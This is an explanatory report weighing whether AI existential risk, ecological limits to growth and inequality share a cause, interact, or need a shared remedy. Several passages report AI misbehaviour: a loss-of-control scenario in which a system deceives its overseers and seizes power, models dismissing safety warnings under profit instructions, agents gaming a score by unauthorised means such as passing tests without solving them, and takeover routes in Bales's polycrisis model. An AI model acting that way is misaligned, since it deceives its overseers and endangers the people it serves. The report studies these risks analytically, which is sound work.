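# AI risk, limits to growth and inequality: one problem or several?

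## Three concerns and three ways to join them

Three worries about the future of industrial civilisation have developed largely separately. Researchers in AI safety fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could kill or permanently disempower humanity. Ecologists and ecological economists fear that a growing economy will exhaust or poison the planet it depends on. Economists, trade unionists and political movements have objected for much longer to the unequal division of income, wealth and power. Some writers now treat the three as one problem or as parts of one, which this report calls a joint framing. Others want to keep them separate, either because they think AI is the far greater danger or because they think talk of extinction distracts from harm that people already suffer.

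### Existential risk from AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the idea in *Existential Risks* (2002), where he required the harm to be permanent. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, would be horrible, but neither would count because humanity could recover. In a later paper, *Existential Risk*, he wrote of "premature" extinction. Hilary Greaves explains in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the word "premature" matters because the heat death of the universe will end humanity in any case, so only an early end is a catastrophe.

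The test of permanence affects the three concerns differently. A famine that killed hundreds of millions of people, or a century of extreme inequality, would fall outside the definition if humanity later recovered. Ranking dangers by this test therefore gives a different order from ranking them by deaths or suffering.

Most work on existential risk from AI has dealt with two scenarios, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). In misuse, people deliberately use AI to do great harm, for instance through cyberattacks or new biological weapons. In loss of control, developers unintentionally build a harmful system because they fail at alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what people intend and value. The system pursues something else, may deceive its overseers for a while, and then acts abruptly to gain a decisive advantage over them. Better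 alignment would help against loss of control but could do little against misuse, since a system that does what its user intends could still help a terrorist.

Kulveit and colleagues add a slow loss of human influence, which could happen without any AI system seizing power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US national output for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. If AI systems do the work more cheaply, firms that keep human staff and oversight lose to firms that do not. Wages shrink, so people have less influence as consumers over what is produced. A state that lives on taxes from AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens, and the companies that gain can use their wealth to shift law and public opinion towards replacing more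 people. In the mild version people stay comfortable but no longer direct events, while in the severe one AI systems outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities.

This argument rests on incentives, and the long stability of labour's 60% share counts against it to some degree, because earlier waves of automation did not change that figure. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and left people free to move to harder ones, whereas AI could compete across nearly all cognitive work. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress in AI. Anyone who expects shortages of energy or materials to interrupt that progress has reason to doubt this assumption, so the second concern bears directly on the first.

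### Limits to growth

The Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, industrialists and officials, grew out of a meeting in Rome in 1968. Its members believed that poverty, environmental damage, insecure employment and other troubles interact, and that governments fail because they treat each one separately. The Club launched a project on these troubles, and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built World3, a computer model of the world economy, for the project. *The Limits to Growth* (Meadows, Meadows and colleagues, 1972) presented the results to general readers.

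World3 follows five main quantities from 1900 to 2100, for the whole world taken as one unit: population, capital (factories and machines), food, nonrenewable resources and pollution. About a hundred causal links connect them. Two positive feedback loops, in which an increase leads to a further increase, drive the system. More people have more children, and more factories produce more output, part of which consists of new factories. Deaths and the wearing-out of machines work the other way, as negative feedback loops. The remaining links tie people and factories together:

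- Industry supplies tractors and fertiliser, which raise harvests, and food per person affects the death rate.
- Industry and farming create pollution, which shortens lives and reduces harvests.
- Production uses up resources, and as reserves shrink, each further tonne takes more capital to extract.

While the positive feedback loops dominate, population and capital grow exponentially, by a roughly constant percentage each year. The doubling time in years is about 70 divided by the percentage growth rate, so industrial output, which grew at 7% a year in the mid-1960s, was doubling every ten years. Meadows and colleagues illustrate the danger with a French children's riddle in which a lily that doubles in size every day covers half a pond on day 29 and all of it on day 30.

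In the "standard run", which assumes no great change in values or policy, industry grows until it needs an enormous flow of resources. As mines are depleted, more capital goes into extraction and less into replacing worn-out equipment. Once investment falls below depreciation, the industrial base shrinks, and so do the farming and health services that depend on its products. Population keeps rising for a time because so many people are young, but then hunger and poor medical care raise the death rate. The team then relaxed one constraint after another.

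| Assumptions in the run | What ends growth |
|---|---|
| No great change in values or policy | Resource depletion |
| Twice the resources, with or without intensive recycling | Pollution |
| The same with recycling, and pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Food shortage |
| All of these, with doubled crop yields and perfect birth control | Soil erosion, depletion and pollution together, before 2100 |
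| Population and capital held constant, with cleaner and more durable production | A deliberate halt, with no collapse before 2100 |

Collapse requires delay as well as a limit, since a population can also level off smoothly beneath one. A carcinogen's effects on health, for example, may take 20 years to appear. If emissions grow with industry at 7% a year, then by the time doctors see the harm from one year's emissions, annual emissions have roughly quadrupled, and the harm from the intervening years is still to come. If emissions grew at 0.5% a year, they would have risen by only a tenth, and a correction could arrive in time. Population has a longer lag, since it can keep growing for up to 70 years after fertility drops below replacement level. Because of these delays, society passes the limit before it feels the effects. This is overshoot, which means using resources faster than the planet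 can renew them or releasing waste faster than it can absorb it. Overshoot can also lower the limit, as when deer overgraze a range and the soil washes away.

Meadows and colleagues insisted that the runs show types of behaviour, not dated forecasts, and that each graph loses its validity once collapse begins. Whether the mechanism is sound is a separate question from how well the curves have matched later history. The mechanism depends heavily on how the team represented technology. If pollution per unit of output is cut once, to a quarter of its earlier level, two doublings of output cancel the cut, which takes 20 years at 7% growth. If pollution per unit kept falling as fast as output rose, total pollution would stay level. Economists call it decoupling when output grows while environmental damage grows more slowly or falls, and much of the dispute over limits to growth is about how far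 decoupling can go.

### Boundaries, the Doughnut and post-growth

Newer work measures the state of the planet directly. In 2009, scientists introduced the planetary boundaries framework, which sets an estimated limit for each of nine Earth-system processes. Beyond that limit, the risk of large environmental change rises. They track each process with one or two indicators. The climate indicators are the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap.

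The latest Planetary Health Check (2026), an annual assessment from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, counts seven of the nine boundaries as crossed, the same number as in *Planetary Health Check 2025* (2025). According to Down To Earth's *Seven of nine planetary boundaries transgressed with worsening trends*, four of the seven are in the high-risk zone: climate change, the integrity of the biosphere, the flows of nutrients such as nitrogen, and "novel entities" such as synthetic chemicals and plastics. Land use, fresh water and ocean acidification are in a zone of increasing risk. Only the ozone layer and airborne particles remain within their global limits. Crossing a boundary raises the chance of large and perhaps irreversible change but doesn't bring immediate catastrophe, as NDTV's *Earth Has Breached 7 Of 9 Planetary Boundaries, Scientists Warn* explains. This is a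 weaker idea of a limit than the one in World3, where shortages and pollution eventually force growth to stop, because an economy can keep growing for a long time after it crosses a planetary boundary.

The economist Kate Raworth's Doughnut adds a social minimum to the limits on environmental damage. Its outer ring is the set of planetary boundaries, its inner ring is the minimum people need of things such as food, health and education, and the aim is to bring everyone into the space between the two. Humanity currently misses on both sides, with seven planetary boundaries crossed and billions of people unable to meet their essential needs (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026, *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*).

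O'Neill and colleagues take a post-growth view. Post-growth is an umbrella term for economic views that reject growth in gross domestic product (GDP) as a goal for rich countries. It covers Doughnut economics, the steady-state economy, the wellbeing economy and degrowth, which is a planned reduction in energy and material use. Its adherents give three reasons: economic activity remains tightly coupled to energy and materials, extra income adds little to wellbeing once people have met their needs, and growth in rich countries is slowing anyway. Post-growth differs from the equilibrium that Meadows and colleagues proposed in 1972, which would have held population and capital constant worldwide.

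### Two kinds of inequality

Inequality between countries refers to differences in their average incomes, while inequality within a country refers to differences in income among the people who live there. One can fall while the other rises. If a poor country grows quickly and its landowners keep the gains, its average income catches up with that of richer countries while income inequality among its own people grows.

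*The Limits to Growth* contains evidence on inequality both between and within countries. From the growth rates of the ten most populous nations in the 1960s, Meadows and colleagues concluded that growth was widening the absolute gap between rich and poor countries. An absolute gap can widen even when the poor country grows faster. A country with an income of $100 a head that grows by 5% gains $5 a head, while one with $4,000 that grows by 2% gains $80. They cite the Green Revolution, the spread of high-yield crops, as evidence on inequality within countries. In Mexico, farm output rose by 5% a year between 1940 and 1960, but in the 1950s the average landless labourer's working days fell from 194 to 100 a year and his real income fell from $68 to $56. Only 3% of farms produced 80% of the extra output.

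World3 uses world averages, so it does not calculate inequality within or between countries, and the team's case on inequality rests on separate evidence and reasoning. They reasoned that growth lets governments promise the poor more without taking anything from the rich, and that a constant economy would force societies to decide openly how to divide what they produce. AI renews concern about both kinds of inequality. O'Neill and colleagues warn that it could displace workers and enrich owners within a country, while a few companies in the global North capture the value of data work done under precarious conditions in the South.

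### Common cause, interaction and shared remedy

Writers often put these dangers side by side without stating how they connect. The Club of Rome's *All we need is futures resilience* (2023), a blog post that gives its author's view and not the Club's, presents climate change and AI as the two existential risks that stand out. Such a pairing could make any of three distinct claims: that the two risks have the same origin, that they worsen each other, or merely that they need attention in the same decade.

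The common-cause claim is that one thing, usually the pursuit of economic growth, produces all three dangers. The interaction claim is that the dangers have separate causes but make one another worse. The shared-remedy claim is that the same policies or institutions would reduce all three, whatever their causes.

Examples from a small town show how each can hold without the others. An earthquake cracks a bridge and the library roof. The damage has one cause, but the roof does not weaken the bridge, nobody can undo the earthquake, and the two repairs need different skills and materials. In another year, rust closes the bridge during an influenza outbreak. The closure delays ambulances, and influenza keeps half the repair crew in bed, so each problem worsens the other. But the causes are separate, and the town still needs steel for the bridge and vaccine for the influenza. Later the town sets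 up an emergency telephone line, which reduces deaths from house fires and from snakebites, though the two have nothing else in common.

The claims also need different evidence. To support a common cause, its defenders must show that AI risk, ecological damage and inequality would all be smaller in a society that did not pursue growth. To support interaction, they must show how one danger affects another and give some estimate of how strongly. O'Neill and colleagues cite one such effect, in which AI-made misinformation weakens institutions and weaker institutions oversee AI safety less well. To support a shared remedy, they must show that a given policy reduces each danger, and does so better than separate policies at the same cost. A common cause makes a shared remedy more likely, since removing the cause may help with all its effects. But as the earthquake example shows, effects can outlast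 their cause, and an AI system that companies built in a race for growth would still exist after the race ended.

Post-growth economists such as O'Neill and colleagues make both the common-cause claim and the shared-remedy claim. Writers on the polycrisis, a set of crises that interact to cause more harm than they would separately, rely on the interaction claim. Writers on the metacrisis also look for a shared cause, but find it in something broader than growth, such as competition that rewards harmful choices. Many specialists in existential risk treat AI separately because they judge it to be a larger or more neglected danger than the others. Many critics of AI's present harms leave extinction out of the discussion because they regard it as speculative and a distraction from exploitation and discrimination. Accelerationists, as their opponents O'Neill and colleagues describe them, reverse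 the common-cause claim by holding that everything good comes from growth and that fast, unconstrained development of AI is the way to solve the world's problems.

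## The view that the pursuit of growth is the common cause

The common-cause claim traces the risk of losing control over AI to a fault in the economy, whereas researchers who worry about this risk usually trace it to a technical fault. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, made the case with a thought experiment in which engineers have solved alignment and built a superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at almost every task. If people still came to harm in that world, the cause would have to be something other than bad programming.

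Pueyo, an ecologist at the University of Barcelona, places the superintelligence in a neoliberal economy, where governments see their main job as creating and supporting markets and otherwise intervene little. Pueyo chose this setting because neoliberal policy already moves decisions from people to markets. Friedrich Hayek, a founder of that tradition, preferred markets to conscious plans because he thought they could process more information than people can. Firms' automated systems now do part of this processing, so governments that leave decisions to markets are increasingly leaving them to software.

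### Selection for growth

Economists of several schools hold that competing firms tend to maximise their own growth. Managers' ambition might explain this, but Pueyo prefers an evolutionary explanation, in which faster-growing firms come to make up more of the economy whatever the people in them want. He also doubts that managers are fully in charge, because large corporations have habits and motives of their own, opaque algorithms make a growing share of their decisions, and firms shape what their employees want.

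A firm's growth depends heavily on its retained earnings, the money it keeps after paying everyone else. For all firms together, Pueyo writes them as:

RE = F_E(R, L, K) − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

F is the value of what firms produce from natural resources (R), labour (L) and capital (K), which includes intelligent machines. The subscript E stands for the state of the environment, which affects production. Firms pay wages at the rate w, dividends and interest to households at the rate i, and net taxes g. Their equipment wears out at the rate δ.

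A made-up example shows how strong the selection can be. Two firms each own machines worth 100 and produce output worth 80 a year. Each pays 45 in wages and 5 in tax and loses 10 to depreciation, which leaves 20. The first gives its owners 15 and reinvests 5, while the second reinvests all 20. If the proportions hold, the first grows by 5% a year and the second by 20%. After ten years the second is nearly four times as large as the first, even if nobody planned it.

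Taxes, labour law and the limits of technology hold this process back today. In the thought experiment, neoliberal institutions have removed the political constraints and superintelligence has removed most of the technical ones.

### What happens to each term

Superintelligent firms would get far more output from each unit of resources, and Pueyo expects today's many separate shortages to merge into a single shortage of energy. With enough energy, firms could recover minerals scattered through the environment or make substitutes for scarce biological goods. Energy use would still be limited even with abundant fusion power, because the energy people use ends up as heat and would eventually warm the planet. Greater efficiency would not protect ecosystems either. When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect, and firms selected for growth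 would use every saving to expand further.

Pueyo is less certain than many writers on AI that people would lose their jobs. Human bodies are made of common elements that nature recycles, whereas machines need minerals that are being depleted, so people might remain cheaper for simple work. But they would lose the jobs that require the most thought, including the senior management of large companies.

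On this view, wages fall whether or not machines replace workers. If machines can do everything more cheaply, wages go to zero. If people still work, firms gain by making them want to work and consume more. Pueyo cites evidence that advertising already lengthens working hours and depresses wages, and he expects AI to make such persuasion much more effective. At the extreme, people earn just enough to stay alive and turn up for work.

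The owners of capital fare no better, because dividends and interest reduce retained earnings just as wages do. A firm with no effective owner, or one owned by another firm, can reinvest what its competitors pay out to households, and would probably outgrow them. Owners are currently useful because they decide where capital goes. But when Pueyo wrote, automated systems already accounted for between half and two-thirds of US share trading. Once machines allocate capital better than people do, owners take money out of the system without contributing anything. He compares them to parasites, which in nature survive high death rates by breeding fast, which shareholders can't do.

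Because wages are at subsistence level and firms no longer pay dividends, households buy little, and firms produce mainly to help one another expand. Governments collect whatever tax they can negotiate with firms and spend it to serve markets, partly through surveillance and coercion.

Bostrom more optimistically forecast an economy so large that even a tiny share of it would be a fortune. Pueyo replies that most of the growth might be in virtual goods while food stayed scarce. Firms would bid against people for land and energy, food prices would rise, and a tiny share of income would buy very little food. He points to recent famines to which demand for biofuels contributed.

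In its most complete form, the common-cause claim is that firms damage the environment, squeeze workers and hand decisions to machines because each of these raises retained earnings.

### Where the thought experiment is weak

Pueyo leaves politics out of his experiment, so it cannot show that governments would fail to tax or regulate such firms. He argues separately that global markets and dependence on computers make it hard for governments to take power back, and that competition would make any arrangement that kept paying idle humans unstable. He also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who said in 2015 that nobody knew how to write regulation for AI software. The European Union has since adopted an AI Act, though a law that works on today's companies might not restrain a superintelligence.

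Owners are also less certain to lose out than the equation suggests. Firms pay owners partly to raise money, so a firm that never pays dividends may struggle to attract outside investors. Shareholders can also dismiss managers who stop paying them. Owners lose out only if firms can finance nearly all their growth from their own earnings and shareholders have already lost the power to intervene. Pueyo gives reasons to expect both, but doesn't estimate how likely either is.

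"Growth" here means the growth of individual firms, whereas post-growth economists oppose the growth of GDP. Pueyo acknowledges that it is unclear whether firms that each maximise their own growth would maximise the growth of the whole economy. A government could abandon its GDP target without changing competition between firms. The argument is therefore better evidence against unrestrained competition than against growth as a national goal.

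Kulveit and colleagues identify causes beyond the pursuit of growth in their account of how people could slowly lose influence. AI companies have reason to resist regulation to protect future profits, states compete for strategic advantage, and some individuals want to reduce the stigma against intimate relationships with AI systems. Ending economic growth would not remove the military or personal motives.

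### Why Pueyo is hopeful

Warnings about shortages, pollution and poverty have achieved so little partly because rich people can protect themselves from these dangers. But they can't protect themselves from machines that take over their role, so Pueyo concludes that a campaign to change the economic system no longer opposes the interests of the powerful. Under degrowth, they would gradually lose their privileges but live much better than if machines displaced them. He expects only a few to accept this at first, and hopes they will persuade others.

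His own account of selection is a reason to doubt this hope. An owner who sees the danger still profits from the race while it lasts, and if she stops alone, she loses ground to competitors. The shared danger therefore gives owners a reason to want a binding agreement, but not to hold back without one.

Pueyo's remedy addresses competition directly by changing what the market rewards. He thinks it is useless to set a few minimum rules and then rely on market forces. If customers, investors and public bodies favoured firms that paid good wages and used few resources, those firms would grow at the expense of the rest. To guide these choices, firms would report their social and environmental performance on a "common good balance sheet", which could include a measure of how dangerous their software is. Less competitive pressure might also slow innovation to a more manageable pace. But the change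 has to come before society passes a point of no return, which could happen well before anyone builds a superintelligence.

### The economic alignment problem

O'Neill and colleagues describe Pueyo's paper as a rare earlier attempt to connect post-growth ideas with AI. They drop his assumption that engineers have solved alignment and argue that the economy makes the technical problem worse. They say that an economy that fails both tests of the Doughnut, meeting people's basic needs and staying within planetary boundaries, is unlikely to produce AI systems that serve wellbeing and sustainability. They call this the economic alignment problem.

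Growth-seeking firms can produce unsafe AI in two ways. First, they race one another for profit, data and market dominance, which gives them reasons to put speed before safety. Second, the AI itself might have growth as its goal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system able to learn almost any intellectual task a person can do. O'Neill and colleagues argue that developing AGI in an economy devoted to endless growth would mean training it to pursue exponential growth. A superintelligence with that goal might treat human beings as resources for its own expansion.

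O'Neill and colleagues support the part of their argument about companies with an account of incentives that many AI safety researchers would accept, but they mostly assume the part about goals. Developers do not train their systems to maximise GDP, and O'Neill and colleagues don't explain how an economy's goal would become an AI system's goal. This gap is easy to miss because they use "aligned" in two senses. An economy is misaligned when its results are bad for people, but an AI system is misaligned when it pursues something its makers didn't intend. Either can happen without the other, since a ruthless company could build a system that obeys it perfectly and a well-meaning cooperative could lose control of one through a technical mistake.

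Companies can also pass on their aims through instructions, and there is experimental evidence of this. In *The Profit Alignment Problem*, Eric So (2026) had eight language models act as assistants at a fictional manufacturer and read documents containing ambiguous warnings. In one document, workplace accidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the reporting threshold. Without a stated objective, the models recommended informing the board in 74.4% of trials. The figure fell to 60.5% when they were instructed to maximise profitability, even though the same instructions included a warning not to overlook material risks. The share of judgments that dismissed the risk rose by 6.8 percentage points. The models almost always acknowledged the risk in their written reasoning, but under the profit instruction they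 more often used financial arguments to set it aside.

In a further test on four models, an instruction to maximise growth raised dismissals by 9.7 points, while one that mentioned only safety had no measurable effect. This suggests that a company's aims can affect the safety of its AI without anyone intending it. But So's "stakeholder aligned" objective, which is much closer to what post-growth economists want from business, raised dismissals by 6.4 points. That result was on the edge of statistical significance and not clearly different from the 8.3 points for profit. Three of the eight models in the main experiment hardly reacted to the profit instruction, although Anthropic, Google and Alibaba had built them under much the same commercial pressure as their competitors. Training may therefore remove the effect without any change to the economy. The findings also apply only to borderline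 cases, because every model raised the alarm over an unmistakable danger such as an immediate fire-safety violation.

Markets might restrain a misaligned system. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy in which firms hand computing capacity to AI agents. Each agent's objective combines its firm's profit with a score that it can raise by unauthorised means, such as passing a test without solving the problem. When agents divert capacity to the score, the amount of useful AI work in production falls, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. Lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, which weakens the incentive to divert more. In this model, the harm comes from agents pursuing the score, and the profit motive limits how much capacity they divert to it.

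Diversion also raises the probability of a disaster that destroys part of everyone's output. A disaster would cut profits but not the agents' scores. As disaster becomes more likely, useful work therefore becomes less attractive relative to diversion, and the restraint weakens. Firms ignore the risk that their AI capacity creates for others, so in the single-industry version of the model they install too much, and a small coordinated cut leaves people better off. With two industries, Pinter finds an example in which firms install too little in one of them.

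This supports part of the complaint against AI companies, since private investment can exceed what is good for society. But a charge on computing capacity or a rule on verification could correct the excess, and a growing economy could adopt either. Nobody knows how large the effect is in practice. Pinter asked AI models for plausible values for his equations, and their central estimates, which are a very rough guide, implied little diversion for now.

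### The remedies

O'Neill and colleagues begin with the goals that people give to AI. Bostrom imagined an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible, which turns all available matter, including people, into paperclips. O'Neill and colleagues blame the instruction to maximise, and propose satisficing, which means aiming to reach "enough" on several goals at once. Because no goal can stand in for another, a surplus of income could not make up for a shortage of clean water. They would use the Doughnut to define "enough", and find it harder to imagine a catastrophe from an AI charged with meeting everyone's needs within planetary boundaries than from one charged with maximising GDP. This is an intuition, and technical tests are needed to establish whether satisficing systems are safer in practice.

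They also want society to use "tool AI", specialised systems that help people with particular problems, rather than agentic AI, which makes decisions on people's behalf. They borrow from Ivan Illich, a critic of industrial society who distinguished tools that increase a person's independence from tools that create dependence. For safety reasons, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues have proposed something similar, a "scientist AI" that explains the world but doesn't act in it.

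Other proposals concern ownership and work. Leading AI laboratories could become non-profit bodies under collective ownership, or governments could develop AI together in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory. AI would be governed as a global commons, a resource that belongs to everyone, with rules for data, energy and compute. If AI replaces workers, O'Neill and colleagues would rather spend the gains on guaranteed jobs in care, education and environmental repair than on a universal basic income, which they fear would leave people without purpose. Their policy table combines these ideas with others from the post-growth literature.

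| Problem | Proposed policies |
|---|---|
| AI replaces human labour | Job guarantee; shorter working time; universal basic income or public services |
| Rising inequality | Progressive taxation; maximum income or wealth |
| Rebound effect | Caps on resource use; taxes on environmental damage |
| Race between large technology companies | Democratic ownership; not-for-profit business models |
| Unequal power and exchange between countries | AI as a global commons; international development of AI; new measures of progress |
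| Undemocratic decisions | Direct and economic democracy; public deliberation; governance by many overlapping bodies |
| Loss of meaning and purpose | Job guarantee; collective self-limitation; identities that don't depend on paid work |
| Alignment | An economy that serves wellbeing and sustainability; satisficing; tool AI before agentic AI |

Most of these policies address one problem each, so the table offers a package more than a shared remedy. Resource caps come closer to a shared remedy, because limiting the energy or compute that data centres use would reduce environmental damage and might also slow the development of dangerous systems. Supporters of growth can also favour many of the policies, such as progressive taxes, tool AI or an international laboratory, so a good case for these policies does not by itself show that the pursuit of growth is the common cause.

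Pueyo's equation implies that non-profit ownership alone would not make an AI laboratory safe. The firms he expects to win are technically non-profits, because they pay nothing to households and put everything into expansion. To be safe in his terms, a laboratory that gave up dividends would also need a different purpose and protection from competitors. O'Neill and colleagues do ask for a social purpose as well as a change of legal form. They expect a post-growth economy to ease the race between companies, but they don't say how one country could leave the race while others stayed in it.

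They also concede to researchers who regard AI as the more urgent problem, telling their post-growth colleagues that AI could pose a greater existential risk than climate change, biodiversity loss or any other socio-ecological problem so far. They take this as a reason for the two fields to work together. But it also raises a question of timing, because they think AGI may come soon, and an economy takes a long time to rebuild. They do not reject AGI altogether. They suggest that in a post-growth society it might work out how to meet people's needs without relying on prices, which critics have long argued central planners cannot do.

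### The steady-state economists

Steady-state economists want an economy that stays at a roughly constant physical size, small enough for the planet to support. Their main advocacy group in the United States is the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy (CASSE), where Dave Rollo works on policy. In *Growth Mania and the AI Extinction Threat*, Rollo calls AI risk the "apex of growth mania". He argues that the prospect of trillions of dollars in returns has made technology companies reckless, and that they want AGI above all because it could replace human workers, work around the clock and raise productivity and therefore economic growth.

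Rollo draws an ecological parallel to explain why this might end in extinction. People and their livestock now make up 95% of the mass of all mammals on Earth. Humans, being more intelligent, pushed other species aside to get land and materials, without hating them. A superintelligence would also need energy and materials, and might push humans aside in the same way. The parallel shows how a more capable species can destroy others through ordinary expansion, but it doesn't show that an AI would try to expand. Rollo supports that claim with a standard AI safety argument, that survival and resources are useful for reaching almost any goal. If so, an AI could be dangerous even if its builders had no interest in growth.

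Pueyo gives a geopolitical arms race as a second reason for the rush to AGI, which fits the common-cause claim only if growth also causes the rivalry between states. He reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction at 10–25%. This is relevant to Pueyo's hope that the powerful will change course once they understand the danger, since Anthropic is still one of the companies racing towards AGI.

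Some steady-state writers hope that scarcity, which they otherwise want societies to avoid by planning ahead, will protect societies from a technology they oppose. Michael D.B. Harvey's book *The Age of Humachines* attacks the ambition of some technology leaders to merge people with machines, and Rollo cites Harvey's hope that resource shortages will stop these leaders in time. CASSE's *The Age of Humachines Is Listed among Kirkus Reviews’ Best Indie Books* describes limits to growth as perhaps "the last defense".

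Rollo also sits on the city council of Bloomington, Indiana, which on 10 June 2026 voted 9–0 for a resolution he sponsored. The Bloomington Common Council's *On the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges federal representatives to impose a moratorium on AGI development unless it is guaranteed to pose no extinction risk. The resolution mentions that private companies in a competitive market will try to build the most advanced AI they can, but it contains nothing about economic growth or ecological limits. In Indiana Public Media's *Council adopts resolution opposing AGI research without safeguards* (2026), Rollo talks about an AI that improves itself until no one can control it. Council members could vote for the moratorium without believing that growth had caused the danger.

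## The view that AI is one of several interacting crises

Someone who rejects the argument about growth can still think that AI and ecological damage are connected, because the claim that they interact doesn't depend on a shared cause. AI might become dangerous because of a technical mistake and the climate because of coal, and each could still make the other harder to deal with.

Writers who hold this view often speak of a polycrisis, a word that Morin and Kern coined in 1999. Many people use it for any run of bad years. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), a study of Hungary's bet on electric-vehicle batteries, keeps to the narrower sense, in which the crises make one another worse. The damage from any one shock then depends on how tightly the system it strikes is connected to others. In symbols, for two crises A and B:

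H(A and B) = H(A) + H(B) + I(A, B)

Interaction between crises can add to the harm they cause, though it adds none if the crises are unrelated. People who speak of a polycrisis in the narrow sense claim that interaction adds a large amount of harm.

### Bales's polycrisis model

The philosopher Adam Bales applied this idea to AI in *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), which asks whether AI could lead to an existential catastrophe even if the world stays fairly familiar for the next few decades. In the scenario he assumes, power remains divided among many governments and companies, so nobody can ignore the united opposition of everyone else. Change speeds up, but people with good tools and nimbler institutions can still follow it. AI agents become common, but none resembles Bostrom's paperclip maker, which pursues a single goal without limit. AI becomes much more capable and spreads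 through the economy, the armed forces and scientific research.

These assumptions leave out most of what the usual story of an AI takeover presupposes, so the argument should interest people who find that story far-fetched. It has three premises: AI will cause several distinct harms, these harms will interact to make the total much worse, and the total will be large enough to cause or amount to an existential catastrophe.

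For the first premise, Bales discusses misuse, accidents and slower social effects. AI could help criminals attack computer systems, help states watch their citizens, produce cheap and persuasive disinformation, and help more groups make biological weapons. He cites the WannaCry cyberattack, which cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Accidents could become worse even if AI makes fewer mistakes than people, because one failure can bring down a whole connected system. Automation could also lower wages or raise unemployment, and the gains could go to a few owners and countries.

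For the second premise, he could have gone through the harms pair by pair. A cyberattack might leak the knowledge needed to build a weapon, for example, and people whom inequality has alienated might believe disinformation more readily. He puts more weight on a general mechanism. Some harms reduce a society's capacity to respond to any challenge, so every other harm then does more damage. He describes four ways this could happen:

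- Unemployment and inequality weaken the social contract. More people compete for a place in the elite, those who fail turn against it with support from an alienated public, and the unrest weakens the state.
- Dealing with AI harms uses up money, staff and attention. Bales compares this to Covid, which at its peaks left British hospitals with little spare capacity. Repeated disasters can also make people give up.
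- Rich people protect themselves. A failure at a public hospital matters less to someone who can pay for a private one, so those with the most power to act notice less and have less reason to do anything.
- Disinformation and rapid change leave people ignorant or divided, and they can't agree on what the problem is.

The point that rich people can protect themselves conflicts with Pueyo's hope that the powerful will change course because they can't protect themselves from AI. Both could be right, but about different dangers. Money protects rich people from hospital failures and street violence, but probably not from an AI system that takes control of the economy. If the milder harms come first, though, elites may wrongly conclude that their money will protect them from the more serious ones too.

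Harms can also form loops. Disinformation makes institutions work worse, which raises unemployment, which alienates people and makes them more open to disinformation. Bales worries most about loops that weaken slowly or not at all. If each trip round the loop adds half as much harm as the previous one, the total comes to twice the original harm. If each adds nine-tenths as much, the total is ten times the original, and if each adds just as much, it grows without limit. The total therefore depends heavily on the strength of the loop, which Bales does not estimate.

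### Three routes to catastrophe

Bales calls the third premise speculative and offers three ways it could come true. In one, unequal access to AI lets a small group gain wealth and power. Surveillance and autonomous weapons then help the group keep both, while disinformation and weak institutions prevent others from intervening. The result might be permanent totalitarian rule, or a world where a few companies or countries decide everything.

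In another scenario, people hand over decisions to AI because groups that refuse lose to groups that don't. This is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Bales adds that the AI systems might serve rival owners in damaging conflicts, or pursue easily measured targets such as GDP even when this reduces the wellbeing those targets are meant to track. He grants that the world already looks somewhat like this, but thinks AI could make it worse because fewer people might benefit, human preferences might count for less, and more capable systems would do more damage when they went wrong.

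The last route is the familiar one in which an AI that seeks power takes over, but under different conditions. If a few powerful people have already put AI systems in charge of armies and markets, a system needs less ability to seize the rest. A weaker desire for power is also enough to motivate the attempt, because the attempt is less risky. Humans are less able to notice the danger or organise against it. Bales's opening assumptions describe only the starting point, and he acknowledges that they no longer hold by this stage.

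He compares his method to the way NASA engineers study how a space mission could fail. They look for failures plausible enough to prepare for, without claiming that any of them will happen. So he sets aside the good possibilities. AI might strengthen cyber defence more than attack, or make governments more competent. A dramatic accident might frighten governments into careful regulation, which would reduce other harms and make I in the equation negative. A search that considers only the bad interactions will always find a positive total. The paper therefore gives a reason to investigate the risk but can't show how likely it is.

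The hardest step in the argument to support is the claim that the damage would be permanent. Interactions between crises could double or triple a terrible harm, and humanity could still recover. Bales expects the damage to last mainly because whoever held power, human or machine, would use it to stay in power.

### Adding ecological stress

Every crisis in Bales's model of the polycrisis comes from AI. He mentions in a footnote that he leaves out AI's effects on the climate, and his argument doesn't involve droughts, failed harvests or lost species. Someone could accept his argument and still see no reason to discuss AI together with limits to growth.

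The mechanism can, however, be extended to ecological damage. A flood occupies emergency services and drains public budgets just as a large cyberattack does, and either can leave a government less able to handle the next crisis. Bales notes that a weakened society would be more exposed to other catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war. For the extension to work, AI harms would have to weaken the response to ecological damage, and ecological damage would have to weaken the response to AI.

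Part of the argument comes from research on global catastrophes. In *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues (2025) study the risk of a worldwide loss of life and wellbeing, roughly on the scale of a tenth of humanity dying. Unlike existential risk, this kind of risk doesn't have to involve permanent harm. They object that earlier research often equated risk with hazards, such as an asteroid or a warming climate. The harm a hazard does also depends on the world it strikes, so they add three other elements to their account of risk.

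| Element | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | An event or process that could start a catastrophe | Climate change; advanced AI |
| Vulnerability | What makes a system suffer badly from a hazard | Reliance on a few staple grains |
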